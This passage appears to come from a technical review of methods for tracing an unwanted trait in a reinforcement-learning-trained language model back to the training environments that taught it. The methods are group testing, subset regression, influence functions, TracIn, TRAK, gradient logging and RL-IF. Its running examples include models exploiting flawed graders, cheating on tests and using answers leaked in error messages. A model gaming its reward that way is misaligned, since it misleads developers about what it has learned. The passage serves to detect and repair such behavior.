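| Halving, one run per round | 7 | 7 | 48% |
| Halving, majority of three runs | 21 | 7 | 82% |
| Halving, both halves until they disagree | about 17 on average | about 8.5 on average | 92% |
| Error-correcting code | 15 | 1 | 82% |

The code in the table is designed for a single culprit. If there are several, the results combine all their patterns and may match none of the 128 numbers, so random groups are a better choice. With two culprits, each result is most informative when half of the runs are positive on average, which happens if each run includes each environment with a probability of about 29%.

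There is a limit to what any design can achieve with unreliable tests. If each result is wrong with probability ρ, it provides at most

1 − h(ρ) bits, where h(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

If 10% of runs give the wrong answer, each run provides at most 0.53 bits, so reliably finding two culprits among 200 environments takes about 27 runs instead of 15. With 30% errors, it takes about 120. These figures assume that errors are independent. They aren't independent when a culprit's share of training is too small to teach the trait in a large group, because repeating the run with new seeds will keep giving the same wrong answer.

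### Fitting a model to random subsets

Cutoffs throw away information, since rates of 0.35 and 0.95 both count as positive. Regression keeps the rates. Developers train models on many random subsets S of the environments, measure the trait in each model, and fit

rate after training on S ≈ θ₀ + sum of θⱼ over the environments j in S

The coefficient θⱼ estimates how much including environment j raises the rate, averaged over the random mixes of other environments.

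If each subset contains a random half of the environments, every run can be used to test every environment, because about half of the runs include any given environment and half do not. The 80 runs needed to detect a drop of 0.3 for one environment, 40 with it and 40 without, can therefore be reused for all 147 comparisons. The number needed would be somewhat higher, perhaps 100, because the other environments' effects add variation.

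| Method for 147 environments | Training runs | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each one separately | 5,920 | Drops of 0.3 from the full mix |
| Regression on random halves | about 80–100 | Average effects of 0.3 across random mixes |
| Halving, both halves until they disagree | about 20 | A single culprit, with 10% errors |

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) developed this approach for image classifiers in *Datamodels*. They trained 300,000 models on random halves of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images. For each test image, they fitted a linear model that predicted the classifier's margin (the correct label's score minus the highest score among the wrong labels) from which training images were included. When they removed selected sets of training images and retrained, the predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98.

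Each classifier took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, so all 300,000 took about 59 GPU-days. Reinforcement learning on a language model takes far more compute per run, but developers would compare a few hundred environments instead of 50,000 images.

With fewer runs than environments, ordinary regression has no unique solution. Ilyas and colleagues added a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, a method called LASSO. An unpenalized fit to all 300,000 models predicted new results worse than a penalized fit to 10,000. Lin and colleagues showed that if only k of N items matter, the number of runs needed grows only in proportion to k log N, much as in group testing. Their method also works for nested groups of data, which in a laboratory could be suppliers and the environments they sold.

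The size of the subsets matters when two environments, A and B, are each enough to produce the trait. If a run includes each environment with probability p, adding A makes a difference only when B is absent, so A's average effect is 1 − p times its effect alone. That is half the full effect when runs include half of the environments, and a tenth when they include 90%. Lin and colleagues recommend sampling subsets of many different sizes, since nobody knows in advance which sizes will reveal the effects.

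A linear model also fits this case badly. If the true rate is 0 with neither environment and 1 with either or both, the best fit to random halves predicts 0.25 with neither, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. The coefficients still identify A and B, but they don't reliably predict the rate after a repair.

Regression runs are easier to reuse than halving runs. Developers can retest each model trained on a random subset for any trait they later decide to measure. A halving search chooses its groups according to one trait, so its runs may help little with another.

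### Related work on language models

The closest work on language models tests hypotheses about particular data. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited batches of training data and retrained model checkpoints on them to see how this changed factual knowledge and gender bias. They chose documents to edit by matching them to test questions, but existing ways of finding relevant documents did not fully explain the models' abilities and biases. Group testing doesn't need such a match, so it would be useful when a trait has no obvious connection to the environment that taught it.

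*Plumbline* (2026) applies a similar search to failed training jobs. An AI agent narrows the problem from the whole run to a line of code. At each level, it chooses the least resource-intensive test that could rule out its current hypothesis, often at a smaller scale. Rerunning the failed job with one change then confirms the cause. Developers could similarly run the group tests on a small model, then retrain the large one without the suspected environments. However, if the small model never finds the exploit, every group will test negative.

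## Estimating influence from gradients

Even an efficient group test needs 15 or 20 training runs. Gradient-based attribution tries to find the cause from the original run. Each update moves the model's parameters, and an investigator can calculate which direction of movement would have made the trait more common. The environments whose rollouts pushed the parameters in that direction are the suspected causes.

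### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the quickest way to raise the trait's rate is to change them in the proportions (0.1, 1), so that nearly all the change is in the second parameter. This is the trait's gradient. Environment A's rollouts push the parameters along (1, 0) and environment B's along (0.2, 1). To compare two gradients, the investigator multiplies their matching entries and adds the results, which gives the dot product:

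trait · A = 0.1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.1

trait · B = 0.1 × 0.2 + 1 × 1 = 1.02

A small update along an environment's gradient raises the trait's rate by about η times the dot product, where η is the learning rate (step size). An update on B therefore raises the trait's rate about ten times as much as an update on A.

If A's gradient were 20 times as long, (20, 0), its dot product would be 2 and A would overtake B, even though only a small part of that gradient points toward the trait. Some methods avoid this by using cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients. The cosine similarity is about 0.10 for A at either length and about 0.995 for B.

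The dot product is sometimes a better choice than cosine similarity. If the update is the sum of the gradients times the learning rate, the long version of A did raise the trait about twice as much as B, and the dot product gives the right answer. Cosine similarity measures how closely an environment's push resembles the trait, regardless of the push's strength. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) summarizes the usual argument for cosine similarity, which is that the dot product overestimates the influence of a few outlier examples with very large gradients. In reinforcement learning, gradient length can also mislead because, as Nautiyal found, it partly tracks how many groups in an update had unequal rewards.

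### Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK

Influence functions, which come from statistics, approximate the leave-one-out effect. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning. They estimate how the trained parameters would shift if one example counted slightly less in training, and how that shift would change the model's output. Let g_T be the trait's gradient and gᵢ the push from training example i. Removing that example from a set of n changes the trait's rate by about

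−(1/n) × g_T · H⁻¹gᵢ

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves as the parameters move. Suppose the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, with no interaction between them. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, then multiplies the first entry of a gradient by 0.25 and the second by 2. The long version of A scores 0.1 × 0.25 × 20 = 0.5, and B again scores higher, at about 2. Removing one example barely moves a parameter where the loss curves sharply, because the other examples keep the parameter near its current value.

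*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) explains that the derivation requires a strictly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Language models don't meet that condition, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches any minimum. The Hessian is also enormous, with more than 10¹⁸ entries for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues approximated its inverse and were the first to apply the method to language models with at least 810 million parameters. They studied only pretrained models, and the patterns of influence varied so much with model size that they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the larger model behind their company's assistant.

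The formula is also harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because it describes a model that has minimized its loss on a fixed set of examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps generating new ones.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which estimates influence from the updates made during training, without using the Hessian. If the update at step t uses example i, it changes the trait's rate by about ηₜ g_T(t) · gᵢ(t), with both gradients taken at the parameters at step t. An example's score is the sum of these changes over every step that used it. On a small image classifier, the dot products had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss from one step to the next.

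The full calculation requires the parameters from every step, so investigators use a few saved checkpoints instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that this may make the estimates less accurate. Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients shrink as the loss flattens. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm usually uses a rollout for one or a few updates and then discards it, so an investigator should compare each rollout with the trait's gradient at a checkpoint from about the same time.

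TracIn also measures something different from influence functions, which estimate the effect of leaving data out. Suppose environments A and B are each enough to teach the trait, so removing either one alone has no effect. TracIn still credits both, because it divides up the change that took place during training. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage when training data contain near copies. TracIn suits an investigator looking for everything that pushed the model toward the trait, but a developer who wants to know whether deleting A would help needs influence functions.

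TRAK keeps a stand-in for the Hessian and makes it much smaller. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, treat the trained model as if its output were a linear function of its parameters, at least near their current values. They compress each example's gradient into a short random summary φᵢ, then borrow a leave-one-out formula from logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Leaving out some minor factors, the score is

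φ_T · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (how far the model was from fitting example i)

where φ_T summarizes the trait's gradient and Φ is a table with one row for each training example's summary. The inverse matrix discounts directions in which many examples push, such as those that any fluent text would strengthen. TRAK then averages the scores over several trained models.

Park and colleagues tested TRAK by training models on random subsets of the data, adding up the scores of the examples in each subset, and checking how well the totals ranked the models' actual outputs. This rank correlation is called the linear datamodeling score. On an image task and a language task, TRAK did about as well as the method of Ilyas and colleagues, which fits a regression to thousands of retrained models, and took 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

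Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, calculated the error from each approximation. The leave-one-out formula added little error, but the linear model and the compression could both distort the scores badly. TRAK's ranking of examples can therefore differ a lot from the true one, though examples with very large influence can still be told apart from those with little. That would be enough to find a single dominant environment, but not to rank several moderate ones. The main proofs also assume fewer parameters than training examples, whereas a large language model has billions of parameters and is trained on perhaps a few million rollouts.

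| Method | Question it tries to answer | What it drops or approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | How would the trait change without this example? | Treats training as finished at a minimum; needs an approximate Hessian for large models |
| TracIn | How much did this example push the trait during training? | Drops the Hessian; uses a few checkpoints in place of every step |
| TRAK | How would the trait change without this example? | Treats the model as linear; compresses the gradients; replaces the Hessian with a small matrix built from them |

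### Choosing the target

All these methods need a target, the quantity whose gradient the investigator compares with the training data. Most research uses the loss on a test example or the total reward. For an unwanted trait, the natural target is its rate T on the test prompts, which has the gradient

g_T = E[(s − T) ∇log P(y)]

Here y is a response, s is 1 if the response shows the trait and 0 otherwise, and ∇log P(y) is the direction that makes the response more likely. If 100 of 1,000 sampled responses show the trait, T is 0.1. The investigator multiplies the gradients of those 100 responses by 0.9 and the gradients of the other 900 by −0.1, adds them all up, and divides by 1,000.

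This target supplies what reward records lacked when we tried to divide a trait's growth among environments. The Price equation expressed environment A's share as Cov(δ_A, s), where δ_A is the relative change that A's rollouts cause in a response's probability. For a small update, δ_A is about η g_A · ∇log P(y), so

Cov(δ_A, s) ≈ η g_A · g_T

A's dot product with the trait's gradient is therefore an estimate of A's contribution to selection for the trait in that update.

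If none or all of the sampled responses show the trait, every weight in the formula is zero, and so is the target. A target calculated from the finished model, after the trait has reached 100%, therefore gives an investigator nothing to compare with. Checkpoints from the period when the trait was growing are much more useful.

A trait that is rare on the test prompts requires a more direct target, such as the gradient that makes a chosen example of it more likely. The choice of example matters a lot. Nautiyal compared two targets for the planted nonsense word "QZXBT" by measuring their cosine similarity with the gradient of the word's tokens in three training runs. The gradient of the word where it occurred in the model's own responses had similarities of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. The gradient of the word placed at the very start of a reply, where the model seldom used it, had similarities of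 −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11, so in one run this target pointed somewhat away from the behavior it was meant to represent.

A third design takes the difference between the gradients of two sentences that differ by one word. For OpenAI's goblins, the pair could be "a goblin in the code" and "a mistake in the code". Subtracting mostly cancels what the sentences share, including ordinary fluency. This works well for a word, but a trait like sycophancy is spread over a whole response, so a matched pair would probably differ in other ways too.

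Total reward is a poor target for finding a faulty environment. If a grader rewards cheating, a rollout that cheats will correctly appear to help the model earn reward.

### Scoring rollouts during reinforcement learning

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted TracIn to proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is older than GRPO and estimates advantages with a second model, called a critic, instead of comparing rollouts in a group. Their method scores each piece of experience by its dot product with a target, but only for the round of training in which the model used it. In slides on the work, Hu and colleagues ask which experience helps or harms the agent at its current stage of training.

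They used two targets. One is a stand-in for total reward, calculated from the same batch and its advantages. The other is the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen situation, which is much closer to what someone tracing a trait would want.

With the action target, they traced how an agent in a driving simulation learned to slow down when close behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records paired slowing down with a positive advantage, or another action with a negative one, in almost any situation. Later, the most influential records came from situations similar to the one being traced. Once learning had nearly converged, most scores were close to zero and noise dominated them. If language models learn habits in a similar way, the rollouts that start a habit may look quite different from the prompts where it later appears, and scores from the end of training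 will be of little use.

Most of the paper concerns filtering. Hu and colleagues removed records with negative scores on the reward target before each update. In six simple environments, including a lunar lander and a walking robot, this cut the number of rounds needed to match ordinary training by 20–67%. Removing records at random did worse than ordinary training. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to produce less toxic text, the filter removed about half the data, and training took roughly a quarter of the usual time.

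*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, April 2026) presents I-PPO, a version of this approach for reasoning. Its target is the gradient that makes a set of human-preferred worked solutions more likely. For each update, a model writes eight answers to each of 64 questions. I-PPO scores each answer by the dot product of its gradient with the target, discards answers with negative scores, and gives higher-scoring answers more weight. Scoring takes about 0.12 seconds per answer, or roughly a minute for all 512. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, I-PPO significantly outperformed its baselines in 36 of 45 comparisons.

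One analysis in the paper is relevant to finding the environment responsible for a behavior. Among answers that reached the correct result, those with negative scores more often contained bad reasoning, such as nonsense or wrong steps that happened to lead to the right number. A grader that checks only the result would have given them all the same reward, so the gradient scores reflected a difference that reward records would not show. Bad reasoning also appeared among the positive scores, though less often. GPT-4o labeled the reasoning, and its labels matched human ones in 93% of a sample of 100.

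These results are encouraging but don't show that the scores can identify an environment that taught an unwanted trait. A filter that discards half the batch can improve training even with a very rough ranking, because losing some good rollouts does little harm, but an investigator looking for the environment responsible for a trait needs the top of the ranking to be right. Both filters also score rollouts against something the developers want, and neither paper tests whether its scores can recover a known source of a trait.

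To trace a trait to environments with this method, the investigator would replace the target with the trait's gradient and add up each environment's scores over the whole run. The sum may be misleading, because influences don't add exactly. Hu and colleagues often got worse results from removing every record with a negative score than from removing only some of them. Each score also covers only one round of training, and Liu and colleagues found that a sample can look harmful at first but prove helpful when its influence is followed over more rounds. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation.

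### Logging gradients during the run

If developers kept every rollout, its advantage and the checkpoint from every update, an investigator could recompute any gradient later. Frontier developers are unlikely to keep that many checkpoints. They can instead record compressed gradients during the run, for each rollout or each environment.

A gradient sketch is a compressed form of the gradient. Nautiyal used CountSketch, which assigns every parameter at random to one of 65,536 buckets and gives it a random plus or minus sign. The sketch is the list of bucket totals. Since the model has about 1.5 billion parameters, each bucket combines roughly 23,000 of them.

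A small example shows why gradients can still be compared after compression. The gradients u = (2, 1, 0, 1) and v = (1, 3, 1, 0) have a dot product of 5. If the first and third parameters share one bucket, the second and fourth share another, and the sign of the third is reversed, the sketches are (2, 2) and (0, 3), with a dot product of 6. Other choices of sign give 0, 4 or 10, and the four possible results average 5. The errors come from products of different parameters that share a bucket, and the random signs make them cancel on average.

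The typical error in a cosine similarity is about 1/√m for m buckets, so it shrinks as buckets are added. With 65,536 buckets, it is about 0.004. With only 128, it would be about 0.09, nearly as large as the smallest similarity that Nautiyal measured between the planted word and its target in the model's own responses.

If all sketches use the same buckets and signs, the sketch of a sum of gradients equals the sum of their sketches, so a developer can keep a running total for each environment instead of a sketch for every rollout. A single total per environment for the whole run would be too coarse, because the trait's gradient changes as the model learns. Starting new totals every 100 updates would produce 4,410 sketches for a run of 3,000 updates on 147 environments. An investigator could compare each sketch with the trait's gradient at a checkpoint from the same period, multiply by the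 learning rate, and add the results for each environment.

Training software normally computes one gradient for an entire batch. When the batch doesn't fit in memory, the software processes it in parts and adds the results. If developers arrange the parts by environment, they get each environment's gradient along the way with little extra computation. They can't tell from these totals which of an environment's rollouts mattered, just as Nautiyal, who logged one gradient per step, could not separate the rollouts within a step. They also can't compute cosine similarities for individual rollouts, which require the length of each rollout's gradient before the addition.

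### Data Shapley in a single run

Developers who know the target in advance don't need to store gradients. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) keeps a running score for each training example, based on the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's result among its members according to how much each adds, averaged over all the teams that member could join. Computing it for training data used to require retraining on a great many subsets. The paper instead divides the result of each update among the training examples and adds up each example's shares over the run.

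For small updates, an example's share is the learning rate times the dot product of its gradient with the target, so the method reduces to the ideal form of TracIn. A more precise version adds a term for interactions within the batch, which splits credit between nearly identical examples. This version takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

The simpler version runs almost as fast as ordinary training because it never forms the separate gradients. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the product of the layer's input a and an error signal b that training sends back from the output. For two examples, the dot product of the gradients is

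(a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂)

Training already calculates all four quantities. Developers add the target text to the batch without letting it affect the update, and one pass gives the score of every example.

Wang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small early language model, while it trained on text from 16 kinds of source. They used a mathematical passage as the target and added up the scores by source, as a developer might do by environment. Scientific papers from arXiv received far more credit than their share of the data. General web pages helped in the first few updates, then scored below zero and finally settled near zero, a change that a total at the end of training would have hidden.

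Scores from a single run also have an advantage for investigators over scores from retraining, which measure an environment's average effect over many possible runs. A developer with one badly behaved model wants to know what happened in that model's run, even if most other seeds would have produced a milder trait.

### When nobody knows the trait in advance

A running score covers only the traits that developers chose to track before training. In 2025, for example, nobody would have listed goblins as a trait to track. Garima and colleagues similarly called the ideal form of their method impractical because investigators usually choose which prediction to explain after training. Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints for such cases and using them to approximate the scores.

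It makes sense to keep two kinds of log. One holds running scores, which take few enough resources to keep for traits that developers already worry about, such as cheating on tests. The other covers everything else, so it has to work with any target, and its compression must not favor particular directions or parts of the model. Nautiyal's first version saved only the first 65,536 parameters. These covered about 43 entries in the model's table of tokens, which didn't include the planted word, so every score from that version was meaningless.

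A general log is also useless unless developers can build a target later, which requires checkpoints from throughout the run and a record of how the sketch assigned buckets and signs. They should keep the text of the rollouts too. Nautiyal's training logs kept only hashes, which identify a text but can't reproduce it, so the study of individual rollouts had to use newly generated ones.

### How the optimizer changes the answer

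The two-parameter example assumed that an update adds up the gradients and multiplies by the learning rate. Most developers of language models use Adam or a close relative, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's change according to its recent history. For a parameter w with gradient g, where g points in the direction of the push, each update computes

m = β₁ × (previous m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (previous v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

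new w = w + η × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below 1, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the long version of A and the original B contribute to every update. The combined gradient is (20.2, 1), so √v settles near (20.2, 1). Dividing by it turns A's push into about (0.99, 0) and B's into about (0.01, 1). The dot products with the trait's gradient are now about 0.1 and 1.0, so B is ahead again by a factor of ten, whereas plain dot products would have wrongly ranked A first. The order changes because A's large gradients also enlarge the number that Adam divides them by.

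Because a sketch mixes thousands of parameters in each bucket, developers have to apply this division before making the sketch. They should also apply any cap on the size of the combined gradient. The running average m matters less. It spreads each gradient's effect over several updates, but with β₁ at the common value of 0.9, about half the effect arrives within seven updates, a short time compared with a block of 100.

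*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the correction matters. Scores from a run with plain gradient descent correlated at only about 0.11 with scores from a separate run with Adam. The two runs trained different models, so their scores could differ even if both formulas were perfect, though the paper presents the low correlation as evidence that the simpler formula fails. A second test, closer to an investigator's situation, compared the formulas within a single Adam run. The simpler formula's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual effect of each example on one update, and the corrected formula's exceeded 0.99.

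An error of that size can make it much harder to find one example among many. Ding and colleagues had another model paraphrase a training text and used the paraphrase as the target. Among about 1,000 training texts, the original ranked 6.6 on average with the corrected formula and 150 with the simpler one. In a similar test by Wang and colleagues, the simpler formula ranked the original first among about 320,000 texts, so the benefit of the correction varies a lot with the model and the training. Training a 124-million-parameter model with the correction ran at 95% of normal speed. Both papers studied small models that learned to predict text, and neither tested Adam's effect on scores in reinforcement learning.

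## Why self-generated training data complicates attribution

Most gradient-based attribution methods come from supervised learning, where deleting one example leaves the others unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data. Removing a rollout changes the next update, so the updated model generates different rollouts, which change every later update. Hu and colleagues note that this breaks the assumption of a fixed dataset. Their method avoids the problem by evaluating each record only within the round of training that used it.

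### Replay and resampling

Suppose a developer wants to know how a run of 3,000 updates would have turned out without one rollout from update 500. The developer could run the remaining 2,500 updates in two ways. In a replay, the altered model trains on the later rollouts that the original model wrote. In resampling, the altered model writes its own later rollouts, and the graders score them.

Resampling is what happens when developers retrain without an environment, and it matches the question they usually ask. Replay needs no new rollouts and adds no sampling noise, so it is easier to study. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 workshop paper by four of the researchers who later developed RL-IF, uses replay to isolate the effect of the updates. It reports that scores adapted from supervised learning correlate strongly with the measured effects of retraining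 without a sample.

Replay can seriously underestimate the effect of a whole environment. Suppose environment E teaches a model to look for answers in error messages, and the model then does the same in environment F, whose error messages also leak answers. F's recorded rollouts now contain the habit. A replay without E still trains on those rollouts, so the altered model learns the habit from examples it might never have written, and E appears to have had little effect. Replay could give a misleading result for the same reason with OpenAI's goblin-filled fine-tuning data.

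| Method | What it assumes about later updates | What it assumes about later rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, and the method of Hu and colleagues | Does not follow the removal through them | Does not follow the removal through them |
| Replay | The altered model goes through them | The original model wrote them |
| RL-IF | Estimates how the removal carries through them | Estimates how they would change |
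| Retraining | The altered model goes through them | The altered model writes them |

### When the two answers disagree

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proved that replay and resampling can give answers with opposite signs. The proof uses a learner that chooses between two slot machines, A and B, in each of two rounds. When a machine pays, the learner raises the log-odds of choosing it again by a constant divided by the probability of the choice, so a win on an unlikely choice raises them more.

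The learner starts with a 25% chance of choosing A. It chooses A and wins, which raises the chance to 50%. In Rege's proof, B pays slightly less often than A. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that both machines always pay and that the constant in the second round is 2. The learner's final chance of choosing A is then as follows.

| Choice in round two | After the full run | Replay without the win in round one |
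|---|---|---|
| A | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| B | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Average of the two | 50.0% | 51.1% |

In the replay, removing the round-one win makes A slightly more likely at the end, so the win appears to have counted against A. This happens because, without the earlier win, A is the unlikely choice, so the learner takes a larger step after a later win on A and a smaller one after a later win on B.

Under resampling, the learner without the earlier win chooses A in round two 25% of the time. Its final chance of choosing A is 0.25 × 99.9% + 0.75 × 2.3%, or 26.7%. The win therefore raised the final chance by about 23 points, mostly by making the learner more likely to try A again.

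Language model training takes much smaller steps, so this example shows only that the sign can flip. For the same kind of learner, Rege proves that the gap between the two answers shrinks with the square of the learning rate, while the influence shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate, so replay is a good approximation when the learning rate is small enough. But the proof requires that no choice has a probability close to 0 or 1, so it doesn't cover behaviors that are rare at the start of training.

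Recording more of the run does not always solve the problem. Rege constructs environments that give identical results under every possible replay but respond differently once the learner changes. The recorded run contains no information about that response, because the learner never varied.

Logs can be enough for attribution if the learner affects its future data only through choices whose probabilities are known. Language model training roughly meets this condition, because developers can calculate the model's probability for every token, and the tasks and graders usually do not depend on the model's parameters. Choosing tasks according to past rewards also meets the condition, because the rewards are in the log. The condition fails if developers test checkpoints and change the mix of environments in response.

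When the condition holds, investigators can weight each recorded continuation by how much more or less likely the altered model would have been to produce it. But each weight is a product of ratios, one for every later rollout, so a few continuations soon carry most of the total weight. Soubki and colleagues found a similar problem even between models only a few updates apart.

### How RL-IF follows a removal

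Liu and colleagues designed RL-IF to estimate the resampled answer without retraining. The quantity they want to estimate is

f(parameters after training without the sample) − f(parameters after the original training)

where f is any measure of the final model. They used a stand-in for the reward it earns, and an investigator could use the trait's rate. The subtraction runs the opposite way from the leave-one-out effect used so far, so a negative value means that the sample raised f.

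RL-IF tracks Δ, the difference in parameters that the removal causes. Just after the update that would have used the sample,

Δ = (η / b) × gradient of the sample's loss

where η is the learning rate and b is the number of samples in the batch. Each later update changes the difference:

new Δ = A × Δ + B × Δ₀

Here Δ₀ is the difference at the start of the current round, when the model generated that round's rollouts. The two matrices are

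A = I − η × average Hessian of the loss

B = −η × average over the batch of (gradient of a sample's loss) × (gradient of its log-probability)ᵀ

A accounts for the optimization effect. The altered model has slightly different parameters, so the same data update it in a slightly different direction. B accounts for the sampling effect. The altered model would have produced some rollouts more often and others less often, which would have changed the update from the batch as a whole. Replay is equivalent to setting B to zero. A sample's score is the dot product of f's gradient with Δ at the end of the run. A single backward pass through the saved run gives the scores of all samples.

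A model with one parameter shows how the sampling effect can compound. Suppose each round has one update, the removal shifts the parameter by 0.010, and A is 0.9.

| B | Factor per round | Shift after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (replay) | 0.90 | 0.0012 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0036 |
| 0.15 | 1.05 | 0.0265 |

When B is positive, the shift makes the model write rollouts that push it further in the same direction, as happens when a grader rewards a behavior that the model has only begun to show. With B at 0.05, replay underestimates the final shift by a factor of three. At 0.15, the shift grows instead of fading.

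Liu and colleagues' evidence that a sample's influence can change sign over more rounds comes from LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft. Two samples looked harmful at first but helpful later, and judging samples by a single round tended to overrate those from late in an episode. A method such as TracIn, which does not follow a sample past the update that used it, could therefore assign the wrong sign to a rollout's influence. However, this result does not show that resampling matters, because the optimization effect alone could reverse a sign.

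### The bound on the sampling effect

Liu and colleagues concluded that the optimization effect alone is often a good approximation. Part of their case is a proof. Over H later rounds, leaving out the sampling effect changes the matrix that carries Δ forward by at most a relative amount of

e^α × H^α − 1, where α = G √L η₀ / (1 − η₀Λ)²

G is the largest gradient norm, Λ is the largest curvature of the loss, and L measures how strongly the probability of the sampled data responds to the parameters. η₀ is the learning rate summed over all the updates in the first round after the removal, and η₀Λ must be less than 1. When α is small, the bound is about α(1 + log H), which grows slowly with H. Over 100 rounds, the bound is 6% of the optimization effect for α = 0.01 and 75% for α = 0.1. For α = 1, it is about 270 times the optimization effect, which is too large to be useful.

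The proof also assumes that the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/h, where h is the number of rounds since the removal. No real schedule can do this for every sample, because the decline would have to start again after each one. For a constant learning rate, Liu and colleagues' general bound becomes (1 + ρ)^H − 1, where ρ is the relative gap that one round can add. If ρ is 1%, the bound is 1.7 times the optimization effect after 100 rounds and about 21,000 times after 1,000. The true gap may be far smaller, but the proof doesn't rule out a large one in a long run.

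Another problem is that the bound compares the gap with the largest shift the optimization effect could produce in any direction. An investigator cares only about the direction of the trait's gradient, where the optimization effect may be weak and the sampling effect strong.

### Measurements of the sampling effect

Liu and colleagues trained simulated robots for two rounds on Ant and HalfCheetah, two standard walking and running tasks. They chose 100 random sets of 4,096 samples, about as many as one round produced. For each set, they retrained 32 times without it, letting the altered agent generate new data. The table below gives linear datamodeling scores for both tasks.

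They later ran a test on FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a small grid. In that test, they removed single samples and measured the ordinary correlation between the scores and the effects, so the last column is not directly comparable with the others.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
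| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

On Ant and HalfCheetah, adding the sampling effect made almost no difference. But in a two-round experiment, the altered agent generates new data only once, so the sampling effect cannot compound. Even the better methods leave most of the ranking unexplained. Some of the unexplained part is noise, and some may come from a sampling effect that RL-IF does not capture.

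RL-IF captures only part of that effect by design. To calculate B, Liu and colleagues use the probability of each action in its situation and ignore how earlier actions change which situations come up. For a language model, this would mean counting how the altered model's next word changes, but not how an early decision to look for leaked answers changes everything it writes afterwards. The near-tie on Ant and HalfCheetah therefore shows that this version of the sampling term adds little there.

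On FrozenLake, including the sampling effect raised the correlation from 0.46 (standard error 0.16) to 0.69 (standard error 0.04), though the improvement could still be chance. Liu and colleagues point out that the loss is much flatter in FrozenLake than in Ant and that the learning rate was 50 times higher. FrozenLake's agent also gets a reward only for reaching the goal, whereas the simulated robots get some at every step. Early in training, the FrozenLake agent rarely succeeds, and it has to reach the goal before it can learn from doing so. This is closer to how a language model discovers an exploit.

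Liu and colleagues also built a data filter on the version of RL-IF without the sampling effect. It trains a policy for a few rounds, scores the samples, deletes some of the most harmful, and trains again from the same starting point on the remaining recorded data. On six control tasks, the filter needed 43% fewer rollouts on average to match ordinary training. It also more than tripled the speed at which a 2.7-billion-parameter language model learned to write less toxic text. Because the filter retrains on recorded rollouts, replay is the right counterfactual for it, so its success is not evidence that the sampling effect is small in language models.

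### A behavior that starts out rare

Suppose a language model exploits a flawed grader in 0.1% of its rollouts, and each update uses 64 rollouts. The chance that an update contains at least one exploit is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6%, so the first exploit takes about 16 updates on average. That exploit can then have a large effect, because if it is the only success in a group of 16 rollouts, GRPO gives it an advantage of √15, or about 3.9.

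To keep the example simple, suppose that every update containing a rewarded exploit triples the exploit's rate.

| Rate of the exploit | Chance that an update contains it | Average wait, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 16.1 |
| 0.3% | 17% | 5.7 |
| 0.9% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2.7% | 83% | 1.2 |
| 8.1% | over 99% | 1.0 |
| 24.3% | nearly 100% | 1.0 |

The exploit rate passes 50% after about 27 updates on average, and the model takes more than half of that time to discover the exploit. If the first rewarded exploit is removed and the later data is resampled, the rate stays at 0.1% until the model discovers the exploit again, which delays the takeover by 16 updates on average. In a replay, the altered model still trains on all the exploits that the original model went on to write, so its rate stays one tripling behind and the measured delay is one update instead of 16.

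Including RL-IF's sampling term might not help much. The term estimates how the altered model's rollouts would differ from the logged ones, but at these rates most logged updates contain no exploit. It also assumes that the removal is a small change, but here the removal cuts the behavior's rate to a third.

The size of the effect depends on how many rollouts each update uses. With 512, as in the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a behavior that occurs in 0.1% of rollouts appears in 40% of updates, so it takes about 2.5 updates on average to appear for the first time. A behavior that occurs in 0.001% of rollouts would still take about 200.

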